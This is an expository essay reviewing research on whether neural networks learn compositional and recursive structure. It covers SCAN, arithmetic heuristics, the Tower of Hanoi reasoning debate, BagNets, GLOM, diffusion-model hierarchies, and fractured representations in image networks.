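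The string they print has five words instead of the six in the published prompt, so it is not the same test. It is still ungrammatical, because its main verb, "glarts", is singular and its subject is plural. Claude Opus 4.6 is more recent than any model in the controlled experiments on nesting described above. But one answer to one prompt is weak evidence, and Futrell and Mahowald say they don't generally endorse the method.

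They also object to asking a model for judgements at all. A context-free grammar can describe exactly which sentences are grammatical, but it can't answer questions about them in English. Knowing a grammar is different from being able to report on it, and a language model might use one process to write ordinary text and another to answer questions about grammar.

Experiments support this distinction. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities the same models assigned. The answers were generally worse than the probabilities, and the two agreed less the further the question was from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy conclude that a failure under prompting is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a grammatical generalization.

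This makes o3-mini's mistakes weaker evidence that it lacks a grammar. They are still mistakes, since a tree with a verb that isn't in the sentence is wrong however the model arrived at it. The researchers couldn't easily have measured probabilities instead, because companies such as OpenAI limit access to them. Questions like those of Madhusudan and colleagues partly avoid the problem because they are about what happened in the sentence, which ordinary readers can answer without knowing any linguistics.

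When a model's probabilities are available, researchers can use them to test nesting directly. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) compares the probabilities models give to "The painting that the artist painted deteriorated" and "The painting that the artist deteriorated painted". Both sentences contain the same words, so word frequency favors neither. To give the first a higher probability, a model has to predict the artist's verb before the painting's. A harder version adds "who lived long ago" after "artist". Futrell and Mahowald count this study among those whose results are consistent with networks that represent nested clauses.

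Probabilities also have a weakness, because no fixed probability separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Wang's *Evaluating the Linguistic Competence of Large Language Models* measured how improbable grammatical and ungrammatical nested sentences were under GPT-2 and Gemma 2. Both models distinguished the two kinds, but only by degree, whereas native speakers drew a sharp distinction. Even a model with a perfect grammar would be expected to show this, because a sentence's probability also depends on its length, its vocabulary and how likely its content is.

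Prompting doesn't always make models look worse. Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and Llama 3 to rate sentences from 1 to 5. GPT-4's ratings matched the expected judgements on every English question of the type "Will the boy who is crying go outside?" They matched on 83% of English sentences in which one question word belongs to two joined clauses, like "Which book did John read and Mary review?", but on only 29% of the Norwegian ones. The perfect score on the first type may not show that GPT-4 tracks nested structure, because Johnsen's example of a wrong question, "Had the boy who is crying will go outside?", has one auxiliary too many. A model could reject it without knowing which clause "will" came from.

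*Large linguistic models* (Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes, 2023) tests the ability to analyze sentences in its own right. The 2025 revision gave four models 30 new sentences and asked them to say whether each was recursive, identify the kind of recursion, draw the sentence's tree, and add another layer of the same kind. Three graduate students in linguistics marked the answers, and an answer counted as correct if at least two accepted it. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, drew trees far better than GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. *Large language models and (non-)linguistic recursion* (2023) had found that a model older than GPT-4 succeeded only on the simpler linguistic tasks, so the ability seems to have improved from one generation to the next.

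Beguš and colleagues also observed that o1 produced nested clauses without being asked, and took this as a sign that it had acquired grammatical structure beyond the patterns in its training text. Murphy and colleagues cite their own results against this, but they tested a different model, and Beguš's 30 new sentences with independent graders are better evidence than Murphy's handful of prompts. Both studies measure a skill taught to linguistics students. Most English speakers can't draw a syntax tree, so o1's success and o3-mini's failures are weak evidence about whether either model uses a tree when it processes a sentence.

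## Can networks combine known parts in new ways?

Researchers can teach a network a small artificial language and hold back some combinations of words, so they can be sure those combinations are new to it. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the best known of these languages, and Marcus used the paper's results as evidence in 2018.

### Learning to jump twice

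A SCAN command tells an agent how to move, and the network has to translate it into a sequence of actions:

```
jump                          JUMP
jump left                     LTURN JUMP
jump opposite left            LTURN LTURN JUMP
jump around left              LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP
jump left after walk twice    WALK WALK LTURN JUMP
```

SCAN's command language has 13 words, which form 34 basic phrases such as "turn left" or "jump around right". Each can stand alone or be followed by "twice" or "thrice", which gives 102 phrases. A command is either one of these phrases or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so there are 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands. SCAN has no recursion, so it tests whether a network can recombine parts but not whether it can nest them without limit.

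Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of recurrent networks, five times each, and divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways. The table shows the average accuracy of the version that did best on each test:

```
held-out commands                                            accuracy
a random fifth of all commands                                 99.8%
those needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22     20.8%
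"turn left" in combinations, after training on it alone        90.3%
"jump" in combinations, after training on it alone              1.2%
```

The random test was easier than it looks. Even when a network trained on only 2% of the commands, every test phrase without "and" or "after" also occurred in its training data, so the test commands were new mostly in how they paired two familiar phrases.

In the "jump" test, the networks were trained on "jump" by itself and all 13,203 commands that don't contain the word. They then failed on almost all of the other 7,706 commands, such as "jump twice". They did much better in the same test with "turn left", because its action, LTURN, is also part of the correct answer to commands like "walk left", so training covered it in other commands too. JUMP appeared in training only as the answer to "jump". As a result, the hidden state for "jump" was not similar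 to that of any other command. Its closest match scored 0.15 on a scale where 1 means the same direction, while "run" scored 0.73 with "look" and 0.65 with "walk". The networks in Marcus's copying experiment failed for a similar reason, because one output unit never got the training that the others did.

The training data were also consistent with a rule that "jump" never combines with other words. Lake and Baroni conceded that a network may lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added some combinations with "jump" to the training data. With 8 of these, a network got 38.3% of the rest right, with 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The networks did generalize, but gradually, whereas someone who knows what "twice" means should need no such examples.

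The networks were also inconsistent. One that did well on "turn left" could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter "jump right and turn left". On the test of longer sequences, telling the networks when to stop raised the best score from 20.8% to 60.2%, so stopping too early explained only part of the failure. A small translation experiment gave similar results. After training on 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy" with its French translation, a network correctly translated only one of eight new sentences with "daxy". It got all eight right with "tired", which had appeared in 80 constructions during training.

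*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that the SCAN test does not necessarily measure strong generalization. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested networks on new arrangements of words they already knew how to combine, such as "jump around right". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), this produced considerably more evidence of systematic generalization but did not change the overall conclusion. Convolutional networks later did better than recurrent ones, but their errors were still unsystematic.

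### Practice at learning new words

Six years later the same two researchers got a network to pass. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023), they used an invented language in which "dax" stands for a red circle, "wif" for a green one and "lug" for a blue one. "Fep" triples the circle before it. "Blicket" alternates its neighbours, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. "Kiki" moves what follows it to the front, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red. The words can combine, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue, green, red, green. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples, then answered 10 new commands with exactly the right sequence 80.7% of the time.

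The network was an ordinary transformer with 1.4 million weights and no symbolic parts, but Lake and Baroni trained it differently. They generated 100,000 small tasks, each with its own random grammar, and in each one the network received a set of examples and had to answer new commands. No word kept its meaning from one task to the next, so the network could succeed only by working out the meanings from the examples. Its weights stayed fixed during the test. The best of ten runs answered every command correctly when it gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers in proportion to their probability, it scored 82.4%, close to the human figure. That closeness is partly by design, because the researchers had trained it on human-like mistakes in about the proportions that people made them.

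They then applied the method to SCAN and to COGS, a test in which a network translates sentences like "A balloon was drawn by Emma" into logical formulas. For SCAN they shuffled the meanings of words of the same type between tasks. The error rates were:

```

ordinary        many small

training        tasks
"jump" in combinations                  99.27%           0.22%
"around right"                          51.13%           0.04%
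"opposite right"                       100.00%           0.06%
COGS, new words and combinations         6.08%           0.87%
```

This is good evidence against the claim that engineers must add symbolic machinery to get this kind of generalization. But the researchers did have to arrange for it by shuffling words of one type, which gives the network the information that the 2017 networks lacked, that "jump" and "walk" are interchangeable. Lake and Baroni also say that children do not learn by practising on thousands of related grammars.

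The method had a 100% error rate on longer action sequences in SCAN and on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that a network trained this way succeeds on a new task if the task is like those it practised on, and should not be expected to succeed otherwise. A recursive rule matters most for longer and deeper structures, because a learner who has the rule can handle them without further practice.

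Large language models may get such practice without anyone arranging it. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that they can combine concepts in new ways when the examples are in the prompt, even though training a network's weights directly on such examples often fails. It suggests that models learn to do this because some training text rewards them for picking up a new idea and using it a few lines later. Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google reported in 2022 that a version of GPT-3 was at least 99% accurate on every SCAN test, including the one on longer sequences. Their prompt contained 14 examples and led the model to break each command into shorter ones first. SCAN had been public for almost five years by then, so the model may have trained on parts of it.

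### Multiplication

Arithmetic is harder to dismiss in this way, because there are far too many problems for any training text to contain. To multiply 49 by 7, we first multiply 9 by 7 to get 63, then write the 3 and carry the 6. Next we multiply 4 by 7 to get 28 and add the 6 to get 34, so the answer is 343. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by this method takes n² single-digit products, plus the carrying and adding. Each step is familiar, and the difficulty is in combining them.

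Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, found that GPT-4 correctly solved only 59% of multiplication problems with two three-digit numbers. They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included every step. To check whether the general rule would appear late in training, as it did in Murty and colleagues' experiments, they also trained for much longer, with one run costing $50,000, but saw no late improvement.

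The models had learned patterns that give part of an answer with little computation. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on the first digits. GPT-3 also did better on problems whose partial calculations had occurred more often in its training data. When it multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a problem size it had not trained on, 82.3% of its correct answers followed written steps with at least one mistake, so those answers cannot have come from the steps alone.

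In *Math is hard* (2023), Marcus discussed MathGLM, a model with two billion weights that its developers trained on 50 million arithmetic records. It got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, against 5% for ChatGPT, but its accuracy fell as the numbers grew. Marcus concluded that such models generalize by similarity to their training data and never learn the procedure a pocket calculator follows.

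That was a fair reading of the models of 2023. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) offers a more informative comparison because it tested the same model with maximal and minimal reasoning. GPT-5 got 97.8% of its multiplications right to 15 significant digits with maximal reasoning, and 14.2% with minimal reasoning. Its weights were the same in both conditions, so it already had a usable method but needed to write out the steps to apply it. Other models gained less, with Gemini 2.5 Pro rising from 20.6% to 42.2%.

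In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the leading models solved more than half of the multiplication problems with eight-digit numbers, while smaller models broke down at four digits. There are about 8 × 10¹⁵ pairs of eight-digit numbers, so the leading models cannot have been recalling answers. All the models failed at 15 digits, but they may have known the method and made errors in carrying it out. Eight-digit multiplication takes 64 single-digit products, and 15-digit multiplication takes 225. If a model has a 50% chance of getting all 64 right, and errors are independent, its chance of getting all 225 right is 0.5 to the power 225/64, or about 9%.

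### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, mainly the smaller Llama 3, solve problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out steps. They found the most important units by replacing their activity with activity from a different problem and seeing how the answer changed. About 200 units in each of the middle and later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic.

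Most of these units respond to a simple pattern. One becomes active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the probability of the numbers in that range. Others respond when, say, the first number is even. No single pattern determines the answer, but several together can. Suppose one unit raises the probability of results from 150 to 180, another of results ending in 8, and a third of results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The only number that all three make more likely is 158.

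The researchers sorted 91% of the important units into such types and switched them off one type at a time. Accuracy dropped more on problems that fit the pattern than on others, by 29 percentage points on average, from a starting level of 95%. They called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", a loose collection of rules of thumb. It did not use carrying or columns, and it made some mistakes.

This is close to what Marcus means by learning correlations among flat features, and his description is accurate here. But the study covers only small numbers, which these models read as single tokens, and answers given in one pass. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model reading numbers digit by digit might work differently. The finding still seems to hold for small models in 2026. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested several such models on 16,991 multiplications. When the small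 Qwen models got one of the lower digits wrong, the wrong digit usually had the correct parity (odd or even), while errors in the higher digits tended to be off by one, as if from a mistake in carrying. A model that looked answers up, or one that followed the school method and made occasional mistakes, would have no particular reason to keep a digit's parity.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known recent dispute concerns a puzzle whose usual solution is recursive. It has three pegs, with a stack of disks on one of them, the largest at the bottom. The player must rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the n − 1 on top of it. For three disks, from peg A to peg C, this gives:

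```
move 3 disks from A to C
    move 2 disks from A to B
        disk 1 to C,  disk 2 to B,  disk 1 to B
    disk 3 to C
    move 2 disks from B to C
        disk 1 to A,  disk 2 to C,  disk 1 to C
```

If T(n) is the number of moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with n disks, then T(1) = 1 and T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, which gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. A short rule therefore produces a very long solution, with 255 moves for eight disks, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty.

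Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers asked for the complete list of moves and checked each move with a simulator. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon reached zero. They also wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles than on somewhat easier ones. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt did not help.

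Critics objected that the models had run out of tokens. The limit of 64,000 tokens allows about 6,400 moves at roughly ten tokens each, which is enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191). The prompt also told the models to include full lists of moves in their reasoning, which uses up the limit faster. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that, in a preliminary test, models wrote programs to print the solution for 15 disks with very high accuracy, using under 5,000 tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also points out that some versions of the river-crossing puzzle in the original study had no solution.

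Shojaee and colleagues revised the paper, dropping the puzzles with more than 12 disks and the larger river crossings. Their answer to the main objection is convincing, because the models were nowhere near the token limit when they went wrong. An eight-disk solution needs only about 2,500 tokens, and the first wrong move typically came around the 40th of 255. With ten disks, it came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves.

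The program test shows that models can produce the recursive solution, but in a form that textbooks and websites have printed many times, so it is weak evidence that a model could find such a rule itself. The list of moves is also a poor test of recursion, because a solver can produce it without recursion. The disk to move depends on where the last 1 falls when the move's number is written in binary. If it is in the last place, disk 1 moves, if it is in the second-to-last place, disk 2 moves, and so on. For three disks this gives 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, the same order as above.

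In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus called the study "pretty devastating to LLMs", though he noted a weakness in its argument. Futurism's *Puzzled by Puzzles* quotes him as writing that it "echoes and amplifies an argument that I have been making since 1998", namely that networks generalize within the range of their training data and tend to break down beyond it. His *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* responds to objections, including that people also make mistakes on long puzzles. Marcus answered that computers exist to do repetitive calculation without errors, so a machine that makes them is a step backwards. This is a reasonable argument against trusting a language model with a long calculation, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the rule, since a person who knows how the puzzle works can also lose their place at the 40th move.

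### Lacking a rule and losing one's place

A system that lacks a rule should fail on short problems as well as long ones, and should improve when given the rule. A system that has the rule but occasionally misapplies it should do well on short problems and worse on longer ones, and reminding it of the rule should not help much. By these criteria, the Tower of Hanoi results look more like occasional errors than a missing rule.

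Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, worked this idea out in detail. They propose that attention never picks out exactly the right tokens, that the small errors add up over a long task, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, the amount of noise r and the number q of directions in which an error can go. For q = 2 it reduces to

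accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r c²))

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. The noise is the same throughout, yet a graph of these scores would look like a sudden collapse.

They tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For the Tower of Hanoi, they numbered the disks in a random order, so that a memorized solution would be useless, and gave the models the binary rule. Accuracy fell with length as the formula predicts. The fit is weaker evidence about the cause, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can match many kinds of gradual failure. A version with different assumptions about how errors add up fit about as well. The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, perhaps because the model used different methods for different lengths.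 It fit again when the prompt prescribed a method.

Raju and Netrapalli found more direct support by changing the prompt. They asked Gemini Flash to turn each number into a polynomial before multiplying, so that 7,869 became 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9, which labeled each digit with its place. With this prompt, Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini Pro did with an ordinary one. The labels made the right digit easier to find but gave Flash no new information about multiplication.

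The noise account doesn't explain every error. *LEAD* (2026), whose tests included OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2, separated choosing a move from keeping track of its effect. On a puzzle with rows of identical checkers, models mostly lost track of the board. On the Tower of Hanoi, they mostly chose the wrong move, the step the rule is meant to determine. Accumulated small errors also can't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs of passengers, which takes only 11 moves, when it could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that river-crossing puzzles of that size are rare on the web, which is Marcus's explanation too.

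If slips are the problem, checking each step should remove them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave every move of a 20-disk puzzle to a fresh call to a language model. The system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

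p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and no voting, a run of 100 moves succeeds 37% of the time. With voting at k = 3, a run of all 1,048,575 moves would succeed about 34% of the time, and at k = 4 about 99%. The researchers' system made every move correctly, and they found that relatively small models without reasoning were good enough. But the researchers had decided in advance what counted as a step, and an ordinary program passed the state of the puzzle from one call to the next, so the language model supplied single moves but did not organize the task.

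### A general rule or wider coverage?

A model that passes one of these tests may have learned a general rule, or its training data may have been so broad that little in the test was new to it. Lake and Baroni could tell these apart for SCAN in 2017 because they chose every training example. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for GPT-5 or its successors, and the puzzles, their solutions and the papers about them are all on the web, so they may be in the training data.

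Training data can't contain the answer to every long multiplication problem, because there are too many. It could, however, give a model plenty of practice with the steps and with numbers of many lengths. If that model then multiplies two new eight-digit numbers, it is combining known parts in a new way, which Marcus said flat learners could not reliably do. His remaining claim is about problems longer or more deeply nested than any the model has practised on. The controlled experiments that tested this directly used GPT-3 on larger multiplications and Lake and Baroni's transformer on longer commands. Both networks failed, but neither was large or well trained by the standards of 2026. Repeating the experiments with a present-day model would mean training it from scratch on text with every problem above a certain length removed.

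## Do image networks learn how parts form wholes?

Deep learning had its first great success with photographs, and its defenders have long used them to argue that layered networks suit a world where wholes are made of parts. In their 2015 article in *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that edges form motifs, motifs form parts and parts form objects, and that deep networks match this structure because each layer combines features from the layer below. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton made a more general argument in *Deep Learning for AI*, their lecture for the 2018 Turing Award. They believe deep networks do well because each layer combines features in many different ways to create more abstract ones. They add that deep networks often generalize better than shallow ones with the same number of weights, so size alone doesn't explain their success.

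Much of the evidence comes from studying single units. In feature visualization, a program starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the activity of one chosen unit. In 2017, Chris Olah and colleagues published a large collection of such images for the network GoogLeNet. Images for units in the early layers showed edges. Those for later layers showed textures and patterns, then parts such as eyes, and finally whole objects.

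In 2020 Olah and other colleagues traced how one unit in this network detects cars. It takes input from units that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels, with weights that depend on position. Windows raise the car unit's activity near the top of the region it covers and lower it near the bottom, while wheels do the opposite. So the network combines parts in a particular arrangement, which a plain list of features would not record.

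The car unit, however, outputs one number for each region of the picture, which indicates that there is a car but not which wheels belong to it. The researchers found that in the next layer the network spread this signal over several units that mainly respond to dogs. The circuit is good evidence that the network detects features in stages, which Marcus had already called deep learning's great strength.

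### Recognizing objects from small patches

A network can also recognize objects without using the arrangement of their parts. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well this works on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into a thousand classes. They modified a standard 50-layer convolutional network so that its last layer processed each image only as small square patches. The resulting networks, called BagNets, give each patch a score for every class and then average the scores over all patches. An average doesn't depend on order, so the positions of the patches don't affect the result.

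The pictures were 224 pixels wide, and the patches were 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. With 17-pixel patches, each about 0.6% of the picture, the right class was among the network's top five guesses 80.5% of the time, about as often as with AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012. With 33-pixel patches, each about 2% of the picture, the figure was 87.6%. Before deep learning, methods that counted local features in this way reached at most 75%.

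The patches that most influenced the networks' decisions were often not the ones a person would choose. The networks identified the tench, a large fish, partly by human fingers on a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. They misclassified a picture of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because the edges of some cucumber slices in the picture looked like apple skin.

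Suppose a network scores "bicycle" by adding 2 points for each wheel, 3 for a frame and 1 for a saddle. A complete bicycle scores 2 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 8, but five loose wheels get a higher score, 10. Covering a wheel and the frame together must lower this network's score by exactly the sum of the losses from covering each separately. Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary networks also add up evidence this way by covering squares of the picture, one at a time and then all together. VGG-16, a well-known network with 16 layers, behaved much like a BagNet when the squares were more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks departed further from simple addition.

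VGG-16 also did well on pictures that kept their local textures but had their overall shapes scrambled, with 79.4% accuracy against 90.1% on the originals, though people found the scrambled pictures much harder. The scrambling method didn't work for the deeper networks, so there is no comparable figure for them. When the hundred small squares that mattered most to a BagNet, about 13% of the picture, were covered, the average probability VGG-16 gave its leading class fell to 0.15, while that of the deeper ResNet-152 fell only to 0.37.

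These results support Marcus's argument for networks like VGG-16, which seem to classify images largely by adding up local features. This is partly because of the training task. Each ImageNet photograph has a single label, and local features are nearly enough to predict it, so the network gains little by learning how the parts fit together. Similarly, small networks kept the word-order rule for questions because it fitted their training data. Brendel and Bethge recommended tasks that local features can't solve, and drawing a picture from a description is one of them.

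### A different tree for every picture

Even a network that uses arrangement may not record which nose belongs to which face. That requires something like a parse tree of the picture, and every picture has a different one. Hinton's earlier solution was to reserve a group of units, called a capsule, for each type of part in each region of the picture. A routing procedure then linked the active capsules into a tree. Capsules had some success on small datasets but did not scale well. Hinton thought their basic weakness was having to decide whether, for example, a headlight and an eye are the same type of part. If they share a capsule, the network can't use it to distinguish a car from a face, but if they have separate capsules, those capsules can't share the knowledge that headlights and eyes are placed in similar ways.

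GLOM, the imaginary system in his 2021 paper, does without types. Every location in the picture has its own stack of vectors, one for each level of the hierarchy, and locations that belong to the same thing settle on the same vector at that level. In this example, each word stands for a vector:

```
location      1       2       3       4       5       6
scene       room    room    room    room    room    room
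object      face    face    face    face    cup     cup
part        eye     nose    nose    mouth   bowl    handle
```

Hinton calls each run of identical vectors an island. The nose island lies within the face island, which lies within the room island, so the islands represent the tree without reserving any unit for a node. Two faces side by side would form separate islands, because an object's vector also includes its position and orientation relative to the camera.

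The islands form gradually. At each step, a location's vector at one level becomes a weighted average of its previous value, a prediction from the level below, a prediction from the level above, and the vectors of nearby locations at the same level. The prediction from above depends on the location, so the same face vector yields a nose vector in one place and a mouth vector in another. For the neighbours, location x gives location y the weight

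w_xy = e^(β L_x · L_y) / Σ_z e^(β L_x · L_z)

where L_x is the vector at x, the sum covers all the locations that x attends to, and β sets how sharply the weights favour similar vectors. Suppose β is 1, locations 1 and 2 have the vector (2, 0), and location 3 has (0, 2). The dot products with location 1 are 4, 4 and 0, so location 1 gives itself and location 2 about 49.5% each and location 3 only 1%. Vectors that are already similar pull each other closer and barely affect the rest.

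GLOM has a fixed number of levels, about five. Hinton suggested that people handle deeper hierarchies by shifting the levels, so that a face they are studying closely moves to the level the scene had occupied. He also thought the networks linking adjacent levels might be the same at every level, at least for vision. The system would then represent a face the same way whether it was the object or a part of one, which is close to applying the same rule at each level of a sentence.

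Researchers have since tried versions of the idea on a small scale. *Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts* (2022), for instance, uses objects made of ellipses. *Modern GLOM* (2026) lists the remaining obstacles to representing such a hierarchy inside a network. Each part has to learn which whole it belongs to, the links between parts and wholes differ from layer to layer, and the vectors for different wholes tend to become identical in the higher layers. If this happens to the vectors for two faces, the network can no longer tell which nose belongs to which face. *Modern GLOM* proposes to encode the hierarchy outside the network, a retreat from Hinton's aim of having the network represent it by itself.

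### Coarse structure before detail

Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to pictures, and the network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The overall layout appears first and the fine detail last.

*Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) attributes the order in which patterns appear to the statistics of images. Pictures vary much more at coarse scales, such as a light sky over dark ground, than at fine ones, such as blades of grass, but the noise is equally strong at every scale. If the coarse pattern has a variance of 100 and the fine pattern a variance of 1, noise with a variance of 4 hides the grass but barely affects the sky. The sky therefore becomes visible long before the grass as the model removes noise. This explanation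 doesn't involve parts or wholes, so the order alone is not evidence that the model has learned how parts form wholes.

Theorists have looked for better evidence by adding noise to a picture and then having a diffusion model remove it. After a little noise, the model returns a picture of the same kind with different details. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) analyses this procedure for artificial data generated by a tree-structured process. It predicts that past a certain amount of noise, the probability of recovering the same class suddenly drops, while low-level features can survive and become parts of something new. Experiments with diffusion models trained on ImageNet supported this prediction.

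A simplified tree shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose each node has three children, and one can identify a node if one can identify at least two of its children. If the noise leaves a share p of the bottom symbols identifiable, and they are independent of each other, the share one level up is 3p² − 2p³. Repeating the calculation gives:

```
levels above the bottom     0      1      2      3      4      5
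less noise                0.60   0.65   0.72   0.80   0.90   0.97
more noise                0.40   0.35   0.28   0.20   0.10   0.03
```

At the bottom of the tree, the extra noise causes a drop of 20 percentage points, but five levels up it turns almost certain recovery into almost certain loss. The threshold is at one half, and it gets sharper as the tree gets deeper.

Other theorists have found similar critical periods in data without any hierarchy, so a sudden loss of class does not prove that the data has a tree structure. Unlike those models, the theory of hierarchical data also predicts that changes should be linked over increasingly long distances near the threshold, because a change high in the tree affects everything below it. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports a test of this with 344 starting images and 128 runs for each. The links extended across the whole picture when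 the noising had run for about 60% to 70% of its full length, which is also when the class changed.

This is good evidence that photographs have structure at several levels and that diffusion models have learned it. It is weaker evidence about the trees Marcus has in mind. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* also notes that the standard description of images by scale is hierarchical but not tree-like. A model can determine a face's outline before its nose without representing the nose as part of that particular face.

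### A horse riding an astronaut

Text prompts test more directly whether an image generator captures the relations between objects. In 2022 Marcus drew attention to the prompt "a horse riding an astronaut", for which image generators tended to draw an astronaut riding a horse. Both pictures contain a horse, an astronaut and riding, so a model that draws the wrong one has failed to represent who rides whom, which is an example of the binding problem.

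Prompts that describe likely scenes can't detect the problem, for the same reason that questions about likely events are a weak test of nested sentences. The astronaut prompt is now a poor test too, because it is famous and pictures of it are on the web. A better test would use many pairs of things in both orders, in scenes that people have rarely drawn.

Results for more recent models are mixed. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, tested the image generator that OpenAI added to GPT-4o in March 2025. The model succeeded every time they asked for a man holding up a hand with an extra thumb stuck onto it, but failed every time they changed "man" to "ape". One ape had three fingers and two extra thumbs, and another held up two hands with a finger missing from each. The model could apparently add an extra thumb only to a human hand.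 The study shows only three pictures for each prompt, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance.

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) still describes diffusion models as struggling with object relations, counting, and matching properties to objects. It cites two benchmarks from 2023 and does not test any image generators, so this is weak evidence about the generators of 2026.

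### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues gave the ape prompt as one sign of a more general problem. Their main experiment compares two small networks that each draw only one image, the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole image. Each hidden unit's activity over all the positions also forms an image, which shows how the network builds up the skull.

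The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A program showed them fifteen pictures at a time, each drawn by its own small network, and they chose the ones they liked as parents of the next generation. The program varied the weights and occasionally added new units. A skull could emerge this way without anyone aiming for one. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into layers without changing what it computes. They then trained the same architecture from random weights by gradient descent to copy the skull, and the resulting picture looks the same as the original.

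The two networks differ internally. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network has irregular patterns and shows no symmetry until its last layer. When the researchers varied single weights in the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, every such change distorted the picture in a way that had no recognizable meaning.

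Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured because it handles one thing, such as the pattern on both sides of the face, in separate pieces. They also call it entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. They compare it to messy software in which programmers have copied the same logic into many files.

Correct output can't reveal the difference. Consider two rules for placing a pair of eyes along a horizontal line, where x is the distance from the middle:

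```
rule A    draw an eye wherever |x| = 2
rule B    draw an eye wherever x = 2 or x = −2
```

Rules A and B agree at every value of x, so no test of their output can distinguish them. But changing a 2 to a 3 moves both eyes outwards under rule A and only one under rule B. The same holds for grammars that generate the same sentences with different trees. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states formally that two representations can be equivalent in everything one observes and still respond differently to an intervention. In the skull experiment, the researchers tested every possible input, which nobody can do for a language model.

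The difference matters when a network has to learn something new. A network that follows rule A needs one change to draw wider-set eyes, whereas one that follows rule B needs two matching changes. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models sometimes have the same weakness. In three out of three trials, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 got such sums right, but the researchers note that it may have learned a single way of adding or may have seen enough examples to learn separate ways of adding different things.

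The trained network might store the skull's parts in combinations of units, which would be missed by looking at one unit at a time. McCoy and colleagues found this kind of structure in language models. To check for it here, Kumar and colleagues looked at the main directions of variation in the activity of whole layers, and changed many weights at once in random directions. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, and the trained one still fell apart.

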